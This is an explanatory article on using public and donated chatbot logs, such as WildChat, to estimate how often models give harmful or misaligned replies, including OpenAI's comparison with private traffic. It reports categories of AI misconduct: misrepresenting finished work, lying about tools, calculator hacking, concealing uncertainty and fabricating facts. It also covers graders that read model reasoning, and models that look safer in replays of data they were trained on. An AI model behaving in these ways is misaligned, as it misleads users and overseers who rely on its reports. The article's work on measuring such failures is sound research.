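Users of the larger Vicuna model were seven times as likely as users of the smaller one to write something that the tool flagged. Word may have spread that the larger model would write erotica, or a few people may have had thousands of conversations with it. A researcher with user identifiers could settle the question in minutes and could also resample by user. The logs don't include them, so any confidence interval for these rates is probably too narrow.

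The stored replies are also of limited use today, because about half come from Vicuna-13B, a small open model from 2023. But the users' messages are still useful, and Zheng and colleagues point out that other models can generate new replies to them.

### Logs from people who report harm

Few public conversations are long enough to show harm that builds gradually. Only 3.7% of conversations in the first WildChat release have more than ten turns. By contrast, the 19 people whose logs Moore and colleagues studied supplied an average of about 20,600 messages each.

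Moore and colleagues found their participants through a survey advertised on social media and by word of mouth, and through the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. Some participants had already told their stories to journalists. The researchers then excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion.

These logs can show what a chatbot said before and after someone adopted a delusion, and how it answered when the person mentioned suicide. But researchers can't use them to estimate how common delusions are among users, because the sample includes only people who had delusions.

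Nor can the logs show how dangerous a particular behaviour is. Suppose that chatbots claimed to be conscious in 80% of the logs from people with delusions. A developer would want to know the reverse, which is how many of the people who read such a claim go on to develop delusions:

P(delusion | claim) = P(claim | delusion) × P(delusion) / P(claim)

If one user in 10,000 develops delusions and 5% of all users read such a claim, the share of those readers who develop delusions is 0.8 × 0.0001 / 0.05, or 0.16%. If only 0.1% of users read one, the share is 8%. The donated logs supply the 0.8, which is the fraction of users with delusions who read such a claim, but the other two numbers have to come from a sample of all users.

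A comparison group would help. Suppose researchers also collected logs from equally heavy users who reported no harm, and found the claim in 20% of those logs. The odds of finding the claim would be 4 to 1 in the harmed group and 1 to 4 in the comparison group, an odds ratio of 16. For a rare harm, the odds ratio is close to the relative risk. The comparison still wouldn't show that the claims caused the delusions, or how many people have such delusions.

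### Logs from people recruited for other reasons

Other researchers recruit donors without asking about harm. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited 1,252 people in four countries through Clickworker, a crowdsourcing site, and paid them for their complete ChatGPT histories. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) uses the same histories to study health conversations. A rate calculated from this group has a meaningful denominator, but it applies only to crowdworkers willing to sell their histories. They could also delete anything embarrassing before sharing them.

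European data protection law gives people a right to a copy of the data that a company holds about them. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used this right to collect complete histories from 300 people, who also answered a survey. Their conversations lasted 16.6 hours on average, compared with 0.4 hours for those of 300 very active WildChat users. The durations vary enormously, so a few conversations that people returned to over weeks probably raise the average a lot. Researchers need such conversations to study attachment or delusion.

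These exports also include the time of each message, the model that answered, which conversations the user shared and which replies the user rated, according to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), which analyses 80 of the histories. A researcher could check whether people give a thumbs-up to replies that a grader labels harmful, without asking OpenAI for anything.

### OpenAI's comparison of WildChat with private traffic

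In June 2026, OpenAI researchers reported how well WildChat can substitute for private logs. They took about 100,000 random WildChat conversations, regenerated the final reply with recent OpenAI models, and compared the rates of bad replies with those in real ChatGPT traffic. They did this twice, for a paper and for a blog post, with different sets of models, so the two sets of results are easy to confuse.

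| | Williams and colleagues (paper) | Sheahan and Carroll (blog post) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | The same three, plus o3 and GPT-5 |
| Accuracy of the rates | Mean error of 2.44-fold, against 1.75-fold with private logs | Correlation of 0.65 with real rates across 19 categories; 95% of estimates within 11-fold |
| Comparisons between models | Better of two models identified 63.9% of the time | Mean rank correlation of 0.57 within categories |
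| Mean error for misaligned conduct, grader sees the model's reasoning | 2.5-fold | 3.6-fold |
| The same, grader doesn't see it | 3.1-fold | 4.0-fold |

The error is the larger of the estimated and real rates, divided by the smaller. With an error of 2.44, an estimate of 10 per 100,000 replies could mean a real rate of about 24 or about 4. Private logs were clearly better, but 2.44 is a good result for conversations that were two to three years old. Estimates this accurate can distinguish a failure that occurs once in 1,000 replies from one that occurs once in 100,000.

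Estimates from WildChat are much less useful for deciding whether a new model is safer than the previous one. In the paper, comparisons between models were wrong more than a third of the time. Some of these mistakes are probably due to chance, because a failure with a rate of 5 per 100,000 would appear only about five times in each sample.

WildChat can still reveal failures specific to one model. Sheahan and Carroll found that GPT-5.1's rate of calculator hacking was about the same on WildChat as in real use.

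### Failures that involve tools

The blog post also reports that errors in six categories, which Sheahan and Carroll connect with agents, were about 37 times as large as in the others. The six categories are misrepresenting finished work, promising to work in the background, fabricating facts, lying about tools, calculator hacking and concealing uncertainty.

The figure of 37 can't come from the same calculation as the 3.6-fold error in the table. An error on this scale is never below 1, so errors 37 times as large would average at least 37. If six of the eight categories for misaligned conduct averaged that much, an ordinary average over all eight would be at least 28. A few estimates that were wrong by a factor of hundreds might explain the 37, but Sheahan and Carroll don't say how they calculated it. It is safest to treat WildChat as unreliable for these failures without relying much on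 the exact number.

About 67% of the conversations in the blog post's sample had no more than two messages from the user, and 3% consisted of a single greeting, so the model had little opportunity to lie about a long piece of work. The real rates came from ChatGPT, where agents are much less common than in Codex, so WildChat would probably do even worse at predicting the failures of a coding agent.

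### What outsiders lose without the model's reasoning

OpenAI's graders for misaligned conduct rely on the model's reasoning, which outsiders usually can't read. If the reasoning contains doubt about whether a court case exists and the reply cites the case without qualification, OpenAI's grader can label this as concealed uncertainty, but an outsider sees only the reply.

The average loss of accuracy was modest in both analyses. In the paper, the error for misaligned conduct rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, but the increase wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.115). With so few categories and only three models, the test could easily have missed a real loss. In the blog post, the loss was concentrated in concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled. Outsiders lose little accuracy when they look for hate speech or sexual content, because the graders for those categories don't need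 the reasoning.

OpenAI had other advantages in this test. Its graders could see the model's tool calls even when they couldn't see its reasoning, and its researchers replayed the conversations with the same safety systems that ChatGPT uses. An outsider who sends WildChat's messages through the API may be testing the model without some of those systems. The published errors are therefore probably smaller than those an outsider would get.

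### Whether the result applies to other companies

Williams and colleagues say that WildChat may predict the behaviour of OpenAI's models better than that of other companies' models, because it consists of older ChatGPT conversations. In longer conversations, another company's model would also have to continue from replies that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote, whose style may differ from its own.

To test other companies' models, Sheahan and Carroll generated replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies, and asked GPT-5.4 whether each reply contained anything misaligned. For 11 of the models, they could compare the resulting ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented conversations. The two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

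The agreement is surprisingly close, but neither ranking uses private traffic from the other companies, so it doesn't show that WildChat predicts their failure rates. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may mostly measure ordinary faults, such as making things up or following instructions badly. A model with fewer of these faults would do well on both, even if neither method could predict rare and serious failures.

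The judge may also have favoured models from its own company, as Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge. They repeated the ranking with o3 as the judge and found almost no change. But o3 is also an OpenAI model and might have the same bias, so a judge from Anthropic or Google would have been a better check.

Another concern is that OpenAI ran the main test. No outsider can check the private half of the comparison, and a company that doesn't want to share its logs benefits from a finding that public ones are a reasonable substitute. These are reasons to repeat the test elsewhere rather than dismiss the result, since the researchers do report large errors and ask for better public data. Anthropic or Google could replay WildChat with their own models, compare the rates with those in their private logs, and publish the errors without releasing any conversations.

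### What a better public log would need

A better log would contain recent conversations and be updated regularly. It would include agents' tool calls and their results, and a code for each user that stays the same across conversations. It would mark automated prompts so that researchers could exclude them, and keep flagged conversations under controlled access.

Better recruitment would help even more. An operator could invite a random sample of its users instead of waiting for volunteers. It could then run the same grader on the conversations of everyone invited, where their privacy settings allow this, and publish only the rate of flagged conversations for the whole group and for those who accepted. If the grader flagged 0.08% of conversations among everyone invited but 0.05% among those who accepted, outsiders would know that the public log understates that harm by more than a third.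 No existing public log comes with these two rates.

Privacy concerns make public logs harder to use. Zhao and colleagues removed personal information from WildChat before releasing it, but a detector used by Mireshghallah and colleagues still flagged some in more than 70% of the English requests they examined. Many of the matches were names of organisations or of people in stories, but one was a real passport number. Almost 15% of the requests also mentioned sensitive subjects, such as drug use or sexual preferences, which no tool for removing names would catch. Giving each user a permanent code increases the risk, because one conversation that reveals a user's identity would link that person to all their other conversations.

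Researchers can share some of their work even if access to the text remains restricted. Kireyev published labels, risk scores and embeddings with a code for each conversation, so anyone with access to the original collections can match them to the text. Labelling cost about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations.

Part of a new log should stay unpublished. Developers can train on anything public, and Zhao and colleagues used WildChat to train a version of Llama 2. A model that has learned good answers to the published messages could look safer in a replay than it is in use. If an independent body withheld some conversations and ran the replays itself, it could check whether a model does worse on messages its developer has never seen.
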